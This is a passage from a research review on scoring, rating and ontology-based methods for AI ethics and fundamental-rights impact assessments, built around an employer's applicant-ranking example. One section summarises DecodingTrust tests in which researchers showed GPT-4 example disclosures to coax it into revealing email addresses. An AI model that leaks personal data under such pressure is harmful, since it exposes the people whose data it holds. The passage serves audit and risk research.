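The designers of a scoring model have to decide in advance how much each answer counts and how to combine the answers, so they settle part of the argument about the 0.70 before the employer's team sees the form.

### From a value to something observable

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) sets out a method with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). A German engineering association, VDE, and a foundation, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, led the group. Criteria define what fulfils a value, indicators are questions that help to show whether a system meets a criterion, and observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. One path through the group's example for justice runs as follows:

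- **Value:** justice
- **Criterion:** detection and prevention of biases
- **Indicator:** whether the team ran simulations before release to find possible biases
- **Observables:** yes, designed for this use; yes, but only general robustness simulations; no

An auditor can check which of the three answers is true. But nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, and the group says each level needs its own ethical decision. Its example is a lake that supplies drinking water and supports fish. Low phosphate is better for the drinking water than for the fish, so an auditor can't tell from a phosphate reading whether the water is good until someone decides what the lake is for.

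An observable can also set a demanding standard that isn't obvious from its wording. Another indicator covers whether the team has analysed its training data for bias, and the best answer is that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". Demographic parity means that, for example, men and women are selected at equal rates. Equality of odds means that qualified men and women have the same chance of selection, and so do unqualified men and women. Equality of opportunity requires equal chances only for the qualified.

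These standards usually conflict. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the selection rate among its qualified members and *f* the rate among the rest. The group's overall selection rate is *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*). If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, the difference between the two overall rates is:

(*t* − *f*) × (*q* for men − *q* for women)

Suppose again that 600 of the 1,200 men and 280 of the 800 women are qualified, and that the system selects 40% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else. The difference in selection rates is (0.40 − 0) × (0.50 − 0.35) = 0.06, the gap between 20% and 14%. To close it while keeping equal odds, the employer would have to make *t* equal to *f*, and the system would then be no better than random selection at finding qualified people. No useful system could earn the top answer unless the two groups were equally qualified.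 The group calls its tables work in progress, so this is a fault in one draft entry and not in the method.

The group proposes converting observables into a label like the one for energy efficiency, with a letter from A to G for each of six values. It considered averaging the observables under each value but recommends minimum requirements, under which one bad result lowers the letter however good the others are. It prefers this method because it considers every indicator necessary. For example, checking for bias does no good if the team ignores what it finds. However, a provider with a B gains nothing by improving a single indicator, so the group suggests adding a plus sign to reward such improvements.

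The label gives no overall grade and does not show whether a system is acceptable. To judge that, the group sorts uses into five classes by how much harm the system could do and how much people depend on its decision. Uses in class 0 need no regulation, while class 4 covers uses where nobody should apply an automated decision system. A regulator could require at least a B for justice in the class that contains recruitment, but the group leaves such thresholds to negotiation.

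### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government ties departments' duties to a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and publish the results before they put an automated decision system into production. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients, such as people applying for a benefit.

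The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of 28 May 2026, has 106 questions:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Risk total** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
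| **Mitigation total** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
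| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Some duties apply at every level, including legal consultation, testing, monitoring and a way for people to challenge decisions. Others depend on the level. A Level I system needs no peer review and can decide without direct human involvement. At Level II, the department must have at least one expert review the system. At Level III, a person must also make the final decision, and at Level IV, at least two experts must review the system.

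The directive does not cover private employers, but suppose the employer borrows the questionnaire for its ranking system and gets 90 of the 169 risk points. That is 53%, which puts the system in Level III. To get the 15% deduction, the employer needs at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62. The deduction lowers the score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. With 61 mitigation points, the system would stay in Level III and that requirement would still apply.

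The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is slightly above a boundary. A system at 60%, for example, would fall to 51% and remain in Level III. Mitigation points come from many sources, including consultations, audit trails and a completed privacy assessment, so the employer could collect a good number while the ratio stayed at 0.70.

A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, not knowing therefore counts as low risk, so a department that has never looked for a problem can get a lower risk score than one that has looked and found it. Publishing the answers offers some protection because outsiders can read them, and departments should be ready to produce evidence for them. One published form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that sorts and triages content,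 shows a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29, no deduction and a rating of Level I.

Mantelero (2024) objects in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that the Canadian government gives no evidence for either the 80% or the 15%. In the version Mantelero examined, fundamental rights accounted for at most 20 of 126 risk points. The government has since changed the questions and totals but kept both percentages, and data still carries more points than impact. These are serious faults in the weights, but any reader can recompute the level from the published answers, which the web version of ALTAI does not allow.

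### Rating each right separately

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) starts from a list of things to describe, not from a score. Article 27 of the EU AI Act asks the deployer to set out:

- the processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
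- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not prescribe a method for rating the risks. Mantelero offers one, noting that the final text is less detailed on this point than the European Parliament's proposal.

Assessors first identify the rights that the system could affect. For each right, they rate four things:

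- **Probability:** how likely the harm is
- **Exposure:** how far it could reach among the people potentially at risk, as opposed to the whole population
- **Gravity:** how serious the interference with the right would be, taking account of vulnerable groups
- **Effort:** how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects

Assessors combine probability and exposure into a likelihood rating, and gravity and effort into a severity rating. Likelihood and severity together give the risk to the right being assessed. Each rating is low, medium, high or very high. Assessors then choose measures to reduce the risk and rate it again.

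Mantelero does not combine the ratings for different rights into a total, because the law treats each right separately. Good data protection, for example, does not make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable. Courts do weigh rights against each other when they conflict, but Mantelero treats this as a separate step after the ratings.

Official bodies have since taken up the method, though not yet as law. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts it for researchers who apply for EU funding. The European Commission's research directorate published this guidance note in May, with a legal notice that it "does not constitute official EU guidance". According to Rijo, the note gives no numeric scores and does not average across rights. Under the note, ethics reviewers should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one.

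The Catalan Data Protection Authority offers a FRIA model that a working group led by Mantelero developed. The Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) reports that the group tried it on four cases, one of them in the management of workers, and found that people with a suitable background could complete a first round with limited effort. This is encouraging, but the finding comes from the method's own developers, since Mantelero works at the university.

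The authority released free software for the model in October 2026. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) outlines six steps in which the user describes the system, selects the affected rights, gives each right the four ratings, adds mitigation measures and gets a recalculated risk. The software runs on the user's computer and exports a report. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. DPD en xarxa's related *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the FRIA with the impact assessment required by EU data protection law. It has a separate table for each of the four ratings and three more for combining them. Researchers have also put the FRIA into machine-readable form.

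Deployers will eventually have to use the European Commission's template. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, presents a draft questionnaire that follows the order of Article 27. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is also looking for deployers to test the draft on their own systems. It plans to offer the final version as an online tool. The questionnaire format renews the worry about box-ticking. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the legal non-profit ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the FRIA to a simple checklist "inherently dangerous".

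### Averages and worst cases

Suppose an assessor rates two systems on privacy, safety, transparency and non-discrimination, using a scale from 1 to 4 on which 4 is worst.

| | Privacy | Safety | Transparency | Non-discrimination | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 4 |

An average favours B, although it discriminates severely. A worst-case rule, which gives each system its worst rating, favours A.

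Averaging lets a good result on one value make up for a bad result on another, at a fixed rate. B is two steps worse than A on non-discrimination and one step better on each of the other three values, so it comes out ahead. This treats every step as equal in size, including the step from 3 to 4. But the numbers only show order, as "low" and "very high" do, so any numbers that rise in the same order would serve as well. If the worst rating were numbered 10 instead of 4, B's average would be 3.25 and A would come out ahead, as it would with any number above 5.

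Weights can also change the order. If non-discrimination has weight *w* and the other three values share the rest, B scores 1 + 3*w* and A still scores 2. A wins if *w* is more than a third. An ordinary average also weights the values, at a quarter each, even if nobody chose those weights.

The worst-case rule allows no such trades. It still treats a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for non-discrimination, and it ignores everything except the worst rating. A system rated 4, 4, 4, 4 ties with B, and one rated 3, 3, 3, 3 beats B, which many people would find hard to accept. The rule also gives a provider that can't fix its worst problem no reason to fix the others. Comparing the second-worst ratings when the worst are equal would solve part of this, much like the plus sign in the VCIO label.

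The FRIA method uses neither rule and leaves the four ratings side by side. This keeps the severe rating visible, but anyone choosing between A and B still needs a reason to prefer one. The method still does some aggregation, because it combines four ratings within each right.

Scoring models turn answers into a rating in different ways. The AI Ethics Impact Group rejects multiplying the amount of harm by its probability, because this could give the same score to going out without an umbrella before a storm and to a nuclear accident. HUDERIA, a model that the Alan Turing Institute drafted for the Council of Europe, adds the two instead, with up to 6 points for severity and up to 4 for likelihood. Its designers wanted severity to count for more, but Mantelero points out that they did not explain why the ratio should be 6 to 4.

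### For and against numbers

The best argument for a numerical rule is that people can inspect it. A manager who chooses between two sets of ratings by instinct also weights some values more than others, but nobody can see those weights or check whether the next manager uses the same ones. With a published formula, a critic can change a weight and see whether the result changes, as with the one-third threshold above. A government can also attach duties to a numerical result without negotiating each case.

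Critics answer that the figures look more exact than they are. Mantelero argues that a sensor can measure the temperature of a room, but no such instrument exists for measuring how far a credit-scoring system discriminates against a group. A total score can also hide a violation that a reader would notice in a separate rating, and a threshold encourages people to look for the last point they need to reach it.

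Much of this objection concerns totals rather than numbers in general. The selection ratio of 0.70, for example, is useful because it comes from counting people. Averaging is also reasonable when the figures measure the same thing, such as a system's error rate in four offices of similar size. It is much harder to justify when it lets a good privacy score offset a poor score for discrimination, and here the case for separate ratings seems stronger.

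### Rating the applicant-ranking system

For the employer's system, the most obvious right at risk is non-discrimination. An assessor who follows the FRIA method might rate the risk to women like this:

| Input | What the employer can measure | What the assessor must judge | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Selection rates of 20% and 14% | Whether the gap reflects bias or a difference in qualifications | High |
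| Exposure | 800 women applied; 48 fewer went forward than at the men's rate | Whether the harm reaches all 800 or only 48 | Very high or low |
| Gravity | The number of posts and their pay | How serious it is to lose a fair chance at them | High |
| Effort | 688 women not put forward; how many posts are still open | Whether a second review would put things right | Medium |

Some of the measured inputs are reliable. If the system were equally likely to select men and women, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand rounds. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a difference in qualifications could still account for the gap.

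Exposure depends on who counts as affected. If every woman who went through a biased ranking counts, exposure is 100% of the women. If only those who lost a place count, it is 48 out of 800, or 6%. If the assessor combines ratings by taking the higher of each pair, a rule invented here to keep the example simple, the first definition gives very high likelihood, high severity and very high overall risk. The second gives a high rating for all three. Assessors could reasonably choose either definition, so they could rate the overall risk differently using the same hiring records.

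The assessor might also rate the risk to privacy as low, since applicants disclose their sex voluntarily and recruiters never see the answers. Under the FRIA method, this low rating does not change the rating for non-discrimination.

The employer could then have recruiters read the 688 applications again before it fills the posts. Mantelero counts a measure as mitigation only if it makes the harm less likely, because softening the consequences would mean accepting some violation of the right. A second reading qualifies because fewer women would wrongly miss out, but paying compensation afterwards would not. The assessor would enter a lower probability, and the overall risk might fall to medium if the other ratings fell too. The lower probability is a forecast until the employer counts the people it finally puts forward.

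## How do ontologies and formal rules represent an ethical assessment?

Every rating of the employer's system depends on a description of what the system is for, who uses it and whom it affects. Organisations usually write such descriptions as ordinary documents, which Rintamäki and Pandit (2024) argue in *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* are unsuitable for automated tools. An ontology puts the description into a fixed form that a program can search and compare with other descriptions. The program can then apply formal rules to infer, for example, that a use is high-risk.

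### Statements, classes and relations

In an ontology-based record, each piece of information is a statement with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ranking system – has purpose – ranking job applicants". RDF, the web standard for writing these statements, gives each term a unique identifier. Two organisations that use the same identifier therefore refer to the same defined term, even if one calls its staff "recruiters" and the other "talent partners".

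A class is a kind of thing, such as "AI system" or "risk". The employer's ranking system is a member of the class "AI system". Classes can contain narrower classes. If an ontology defines ranking applicants as a kind of recruitment, and recruitment as a kind of employment decision, a program called a reasoner can derive that the system's purpose is an employment decision without anyone entering that statement.

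Designers work out which classes and relations they need by writing competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. Rintamäki and Pandit wrote eight for the FRIA, including when the assessment took place, which fundamental rights the system affects and which authorities the deployer notified. Such questions can expose gaps in a design. For example, an ontology that lists measures and risks separately can't answer "which measure addresses which risk?" unless it also has a relation between them. But being able to answer a competency question shows only that the ontology has a place for the answer. If the assessor forgot about non-discrimination, a search for the affected rights will return a list without it.

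### Why "not stated" does not mean "false"

If the employer's record doesn't mention a bias test, a reasoner for web ontologies cannot conclude that nobody tested the system for bias. Such reasoners follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may be true or false, since somebody may have recorded it elsewhere. A timetable, by contrast, lists every train, so a passenger who can't find a 10:15 can conclude that there isn't one.

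Under this assumption, missing information may not produce an error. Suppose the ontology states that every high-risk system has a human overseer, and the employer records a high-risk system without naming one. The reasoner derives that the system has an overseer whose name is unknown. That inference would be sensible in a medical ontology, where every patient has a mother even if the file does not name her. In a compliance check, it treats the requirement as met when the employer has not shown that it is.

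Validation rules, usually written in SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), solve this problem. Each rule, or shape, lists what a record must contain. A shape for high-risk systems might require at least one named overseer, at least one purpose and a date for every bias test. The validator works only with the statements it has, so it reports a missing overseer as a fault. It doesn't check whether an entry is true, so a record that names a recruiter who left last year as the overseer would pass.

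A reasoner can detect contradictions if the designers have declared which classes exclude each other. If they declare that no system can be both "FRIA required" and "FRIA not required", the reasoner flags a record with both entries as inconsistent. Without that declaration, it accepts both. A similar rule would have detected the contradiction when EMNLP authors reported using no data and then said they had documented it.

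### The AI Risk Ontology and its vocabulary

Golpayegani and colleagues began the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The Act sets out essential requirements and leaves much of the detail to European technical standards, which were not ready. The researchers therefore took definitions from the Act where it had them. They filled the gaps from international standards that seemed likely to be the basis for the European ones, mainly those on risk management and AI terminology. Each definition links to its source, so a reader can see whether it comes from the Act or from a standard.

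AIRO has 56 classes, 61 relations between things, and three properties for plain values such as dates. Some of the classes describe a use of AI, including its purpose, its users and the people it affects. Others describe risk, and a relation called "has risk" connects the two parts. For the employer's system, the main risk classes might contain these entries:

- **Risk source:** past hiring decisions that favoured men
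- **Risk:** the system may learn to prefer men
- **Consequence:** the employer overlooks qualified women
- **Impact:** those women lose a fair chance at a job
- **Risk control:** a bias test before each hiring round

Consequence and impact are separate because the international standards define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to people. An employer that recorded only consequences could describe the problem as a shortage of good candidates and leave out any harm to people.

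The researchers had to keep up with the seven versions of the Act, including the original proposal, Council drafts, Parliament amendments and the final law. The general concepts hardly changed, but the specific entries under them, such as the purposes that count as high-risk, kept changing. The researchers first put everything in one ontology, then later moved the specific entries into a separate vocabulary, VAIR, so that they could update it without changing the core ontology.

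VAIR has 402 classes, including 118 purposes, 44 risk sources, 17 kinds of people affected by AI systems and 11 domains, such as education. Some of the purposes were in drafts of Annex III but not in the final law. The researchers kept them to make the vocabulary more complete, so a purpose can be in VAIR without being high-risk under the law.

To identify high-risk uses, Golpayegani and colleagues reduced the entries in Annex III to combinations of five concepts:

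- the domain in which the system operates
- its purpose
- its capability, such as facial recognition
- its user
- the people subject to it

A single concept is rarely enough to classify a system. Proctify, an exam-monitoring tool the researchers invented as an example, analyses video of students' faces. It probably counts as high-risk because it operates in education and is meant to detect prohibited behaviour during tests. The same video analysis in a film studio would not match that high-risk entry. The researchers have written SHACL shapes to detect such combinations, and others to detect practices that the Act bans.

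### Running a rule on the applicant-ranking system

The employer's system might have the following description. The relations between the system and its features come from AIRO, and the other terms are in plain English.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking system | is a | AI system |
| Ranking system | is applied within domain | Employment |
| Ranking system | has purpose | Ranking job applicants |
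| Ranking system | has capability | Scoring application forms |
| Ranking system | has AI user | Recruiter |
| Ranking system | has AI subject | Job applicant |
| Ranking job applicants | is a kind of | Selecting job applicants |

A simplified rule for recruitment could then be: if an AI system is applied within employment, its purpose is selecting job applicants or a kind of it, and its subjects are job applicants, then it is high-risk. (The real entry in Annex III is longer, and the Act has exceptions.)

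The domain matches the rule directly. The rule does not use the term "ranking job applicants", but the last row of the table lists this purpose as a kind of selection, so it matches too. The subjects also match, so the program classifies the system as high-risk. The program does not need the capability or the user for this rule, though other entries in Annex III depend on them.

If the employer instead enters the purpose as "scheduling interviews", it can explain that the system only puts applications in order and that recruiters interview people in that order until they have filled the posts. Scheduling is not a kind of selection in this ontology, so the rule no longer applies. The program does not flag the system, even though the software, the training data and the 352 people it puts forward are the same as before.

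The system would probably still be high-risk in law, because its ranking largely decides who gets an interview. The designers could make the new wording less effective by adding a rule about outputs, since AIRO has a relation for what a system produces. Any system in employment that produces a ranked list of applicants would then be classed as high-risk, whatever its stated purpose. The employer could relabel the output as well, but would find it harder to justify calling a ranked list of applicants something else. It is hard to know what purpose to enter for a general-purpose chatbot, because it has no fixed one.

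The rule does not use the selection ratio under either description, because "high-risk" is a legal category, not a measure of how the system treats women.

### How well has AIRO been tested?

Golpayegani and colleagues checked AIRO and VAIR for logical consistency with two reasoners and used other software to look for common design faults. That software flagged some classes that were not declared mutually exclusive. The designers had left these declarations out because the classes can share members. For example, an employer that builds its own system is both a "provider" and a "deployer". The omission is reasonable, but it means that a reasoner will miss some mistaken combinations. Another program gave both ontologies the maximum score on the FAIR principles, which concern whether data are findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, not fairness.

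The researchers also used AIRO's terms to describe Proctify and two real systems from a public collection of AI incidents. The first, Uber's Real-Time ID check, used facial recognition to confirm drivers' identities, and drivers could lose their contracts if it failed to recognise them twice in a row. Spanish police use the second, VioGén, to estimate whether a victim of gender violence will be attacked again. Officers could raise VioGén's risk scores, but in most cases they trusted the scores despite warning signs. People had already reported harm from both systems, so these descriptions show that AIRO can record known problems but don't show whether it would help anyone foresee new ones.

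AIRO and VAIR are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), a set of machine-readable terms for describing how organisations use personal data. A community group at W3C, the main web standards organisation, maintains DPV. The group based it mainly on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but has since added modules for AI and the AI Act and expanded those on technology and risk. An employer that uses DPV can therefore describe its ranking system once and use that description for both the GDPR and the AI Act. Experts in the group reviewed the concepts from AIRO and VAIR before accepting them, but the review was not independent, because Golpayegani and Pandit helped write both AIRO and DPV.

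To assess uptake, Golpayegani and colleagues analysed works that cited their earlier papers, as of July 2026. They found 63 that cited the AIRO paper and 58 that cited the VAIR paper. They give the total as 121, but ten works cited both, so there seem to be 111 different works. Many mention the ontologies only as related research. Researchers reused AIRO in 22 of the 63 works and VAIR in 8 of the 58, sometimes just as a readable list of concepts. Researchers at IBM reused AIRO in a system for managing AI risks, and a group at Nokia Bell Labs adopted the five-concept method in a series of papers.

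This is respectable for a specialised research tool, though some of the reuse is not independent. The count excludes citing works by AIRO's first author but includes those by its other authors. Only two works reused AIRO through DPV, and Pandit is an author of one. Citation counts also don't measure how many companies use the ontologies to check their own systems.

### Four other designs

Rintamäki and Pandit built the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) ontology to extend the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV). It has a class or relation for each item in Article 27 of the EU AI Act, from the duration of use to complaint procedures, and for the earlier decision on whether the deployer needs an assessment. It separates a system's intended purpose from its intended use, which is how a deployer applies it in a particular setting. For example, an employer could use the same ranking tool, with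 the same purpose, for warehouse shifts and for medical training, and record different people and risks for each use.

Writing the law as an ontology also revealed a difference between a "data subject" in data protection law and an affected person under Article 27. A data subject is someone whose data an organisation processes, whereas Article 27 covers anyone the AI system is likely to affect. For example, a system that plans bus routes can affect people whose data it never handles. Rintamäki and Pandit propose either broadening DPV's existing term or creating a more general one.

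The Ethical Assessment Ontology records the reasoning behind an expert's assessment of a new technology. In *EA-Ontology*, Vázquez-Flores, Montiel-Ponsoda and Poveda-Villalón (2022) describe it as preliminary work. It has 79 ethical issues in four groups (harm and risk, rights, well-being, and the common good), and an assessor can rate how likely and how severe each one is. It also has classes for expectations, such as claims that a technology will work, that people will use it or that it will solve a social problem. An assessor can link each claim to the passages that support it. If the employer says that its system finds better candidates, the record would have a place for the evidence, and a reader could easily see if there was none.

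The ontology of ethical AI principles (AIPO) describes published guidelines rather than AI systems. It treats each principle as a concept and each guideline as a document, using existing vocabularies that Sharma, Kyosev and Kunkel (2025) list in *Ethical AI*. One of these, SKOS, has separate relations for exact, close and related matches. A researcher could use them to record that fairness in the Internet Society's paper is related to fairness in New Zealand's principles but not the same. A program can then search hundreds of guidelines without treating every use of "fairness" as equivalent, but someone still has to read both documents and choose the relation.

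Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo (2024) propose software that would assess whether a system complies with ethical principles. *A semi-automated software model to support AI ethics compliance assessment* describes two levels of assessment. The first is a general check. If the system fails it, the software labels the system unethical and stops. The second covers detailed requirements for the sector. In their example, a school uses an online learning platform. The software first checks whether the school has policies on privacy and accountability. If it does, the software then checks details such as whether parents or students can have their data deleted, and reports which requirements the platform breaks and why.

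The general check seems badly placed in this example. A harmless system would fail if its owner had never written a policy, while the employer's system would pass if the employer had adopted any policy on fairness. Many of the detailed questions would also suit an ordinary checklist. Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo had not built the software, and they say that it "cannot entirely replace a human being", because a person must still decide whether a result the software classed as acceptable really is. They also list problems that better programming would not solve, including who should have the authority to approve the results and how to choose between conflicting measures of fairness.

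### From a named risk to a test result

An ontology can record that a system may treat women unfairly without giving anyone a way to find out whether it does. The auditing company Eticas tries to link each recorded risk to a way of testing for it. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe a hierarchy of 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories of risk, with each subcategory narrow enough for one test method. They split any risk that needs two methods and merge any two risks that auditors would always test together.

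Ontologies also distinguish a risk from the mechanisms through which it appears, and distinguish both from their causes. Many lists put "discriminatory outcomes" (a risk), "dataset bias" (a mechanism) and "lack of team diversity" (a cause) side by side, although an auditor would measure the outcomes, look for the bias and make recommendations about the team.

Their worked example is the leakage of personal information. One mechanism is that a model reveals personal data that somebody has entered into it. The test data come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, in which researchers tried to get an early version of GPT-4 to reveal email addresses:

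| Examples of disclosure shown to the model first | Addresses it disclosed | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The grade depends on the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. The average disclosure rate of 45% would hide that the model's protection worked only when nobody put pressure on it. The thresholds also vary by mechanism. The highest severity starts at a disclosure rate of 60% for data that a user has entered, but at 30% for data that the model memorised in training, because the user may not know those data are there. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe these thresholds as a first attempt. A third mechanism, in which one customer's data reach another, had no test yet, so the record has an empty slot for it.

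The employer's ratio of 0.70 fits the taxonomy's subcategory of worse outcomes for protected groups, whose mechanisms include the uneven distribution of opportunities such as jobs. But Eticas publishes the thresholds only for the leakage example and keeps the rest for its own audits. An outsider could therefore classify the problem but not work out how severe Eticas would consider it. Eticas also hasn't made 38 of the 70 subcategories public.

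### Rules about what ought to happen

Deontic logic is a way of writing and reasoning about duties. If φ stands for a statement such as "a recruiter reviews every rejection", then:

- *O*φ means that φ is obligatory
- *P*φ means that φ is permitted
- *O*¬φ means that φ is forbidden, because "not φ" is obligatory

Logicians define these operators by considering all the situations in which everyone follows the rules. *O*φ is true if φ holds in all of them, and *P*φ is true if φ holds in at least one. The real situation may not be one of them, so a program cannot derive from *O*φ that the duty has been carried out, in this case that recruiters are reviewing rejections.

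Temporal operators add time. □φ means that φ is true now and always will be, ◇φ means that φ is true now or will be at some point, and φ *U* ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true. The employer could combine the two kinds of operator in a rule about updates:

□(Changed → *O*◇Tested)

This formula requires that whenever the employer changes the system, the employer tests it at some point. It sets no deadline, so a test decades later would comply.

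In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) use this kind of logic to check AI systems. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property. They define a system as fair as long as it does not consider sensitive attributes when it makes decisions, and a note adds that discrimination through indirect signals is also unfair. One of their requirements is:

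Ethical(*x*) → □Fair(*x*)

An ethical system is fair now and at every later time. Two more of their axioms, or starting assumptions, are that an unfair system is biased and that a biased system is not ethical. It follows that if a system ever becomes unfair, it will be unethical at that point:

◇¬Fair(*x*) → ◇¬Ethical(*x*)

The formula □Fair(*x*) covers future hiring rounds as well as those already observed, so no number of fair rounds could prove it, though a single unfair one would refute it. A proof has to rely on assumptions about how the system will behave.

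Priya and Rao applied their method to COMPAS and to a system that predicts loan approvals. They wrote the properties as formulas and checked them with an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. Both systems satisfied some important fairness and non-discrimination properties and failed others. When a property fails, the method can generate a counterexample for developers to examine. The method cannot settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, because the prover uses whatever definition of fairness the researchers give it. Priya and Rao acknowledge that their definition covers only some of the ideas people have about fairness.

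A valid proof can also be misleading if the formula does not match its description. Priya and Rao describe one theorem as showing that an ethical system never has "intermittent fairness". The formula allows two possibilities. Either the system is always fair, or it is fair at some point and meets this condition:

□(¬Fair(*x*) *U* Fair(*x*))

The condition requires only that every unfair period comes to an end. A system that alternated daily between fair and unfair forever would satisfy it. The proof is still valid, because an earlier axiom requires an ethical system to be fair at all times. But a company that adopted the theorem's formula as its standard would allow the recurring unfairness that the description rules out.

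According to another theorem, a biased system that keeps learning from new data will eventually lose its bias in use. This follows directly from an axiom that is nearly the same claim. If the employer retrained its system every year on the people it had just hired, the system would meet the definition of a learning system. The theorem would then imply that its bias will disappear, even though each year's data could reinforce the preference for men. Priya and Rao defend the axiom as a description of how many modern systems work, but in the employer's case it assumes what an auditor would want to test. One advantage of the formal notation is that it makes the assumption explicit, so a critic can find and reject it.

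Other researchers use such logic to check decisions against rules that people have already chosen. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, a 2026 paper on the use of financial data in mental health research, began with an ethics review and a data protection assessment before turning the issues into formulas. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes earlier work by Dennis and colleagues, who showed that verification can prove that an autonomous system picks the most ethical plan available under a given policy, though such a proof is equally valid when the policy is bad.

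### What the models catch and what they miss

Some problems in the employer's record are easy for a program to find, and others are almost impossible:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| The record lists the FRIA as both required and not required | A reasoner finds the contradiction if the ontology declares that the two exclude each other |
| The bias test has no date | A validation rule reports the gap |
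| The EU adds a use to Annex III | The employer changes one rule and runs it again on all its records |
| The record shows 140 women selected instead of 112 | The program accepts the figure unless it can compare it with another one |
| The system ranks carers too low, and the ontology has no class for them | The program finds nothing until somebody adds the class |

The most practical advantage of formal rules is probably that a company can rerun them. The EU can amend its list of high-risk uses, and without formal rules a company with 200 AI systems would have to reread 200 documents after each change. The company would still need good descriptions of its systems, because a new rule may depend on something that nobody recorded.

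False entries are harder to deal with. If the record wrongly lists 140 women as selected, the women's rate becomes 17.5% and the ratio rises to 0.875, which looks much better. A rule that the men and women selected must add up to the recorded total of 352 would catch the error, since 240 and 140 make 380. If someone had also changed the total to 380, the record would be consistent but wrong, and only a comparison with the hiring files would reveal the error.

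An assessment can also miss a problem when everyone has been honest, because the ontology lacks a class for the people affected. Applicants who took time off to care for relatives might do badly in the ranking whatever their gender. If the ontology has classes for women and men but not for carers, working through its classes will not prompt a team to look for this. AIRO and VAIR can be extended, so the team could add a class in minutes, but someone would have to think of it first.

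Researchers usually test whether these models' definitions are consistent, whether the ontology can answer its competency questions, and whether it can describe a few examples. Some proposals have had less testing. Sharma and colleagues suggest building ethical rules from small units that pair a concept with a judgement, such as "stealing is bad". They conclude that their system "effectively identifies ethical risks", but they ran no experiment and based the proposal on literature, expert opinion and theory. By contrast, in *Development of an AI Solution for a fast Assessment of Ethical Risks*, Burkhardt, Lachenmaier and Herbst (2025) used a literature review and expert interviews to link ethical values to uses of AI, then tried the resulting ontology in a prototype recommender system.

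None of these tests shows that people reach better ethical verdicts with an ontology than without one. There are still good reasons to use an ontology, since a consistent record may save an assessor time and make omissions easier to spot. To find out whether it would also have led the employer's team to count the women applicants sooner, researchers would need to compare a team using an ontology with one that wrote its assessment in ordinary prose.

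## What can an outside auditor verify from each kind of record?

The employer could now hand an auditor a fairness policy, a completed checklist, a set of risk ratings and a machine-readable description of its ranking system. What these records prove depends on which of four things the auditor wants to verify:

- that a process took place, such as a bias test before the hiring round
- that the record is complete and consistent, so that the men and women selected add up to 352
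- that the record's claims about the system are true, including the selection rate of 14% for women
- that people come to no harm, which here means that qualified women did not lose a fair chance at a job

An auditor has to verify each of these separately, because a team can run a bias test and leave the result out of its record, and a consistent record can contain invented figures. Even an accurate ratio of 0.70 does not show whether the system harmed anyone.

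### What each record can support

The table adds a fifth kind of record, the assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to evidence through sub-claims. In the table, the auditor is assumed to have only the record and any documents attached to it.

| | A process took place | The record is complete and consistent | Claims about the system are true | People come to no harm |
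|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle catalogue | Adoption only | Topics only | No | No |
| Checklist | Weak support | Yes, for its own questions | Only if answers cite data | No |
| Scoring model | Weak support | Yes, including the arithmetic | Only if inputs come with data | No |
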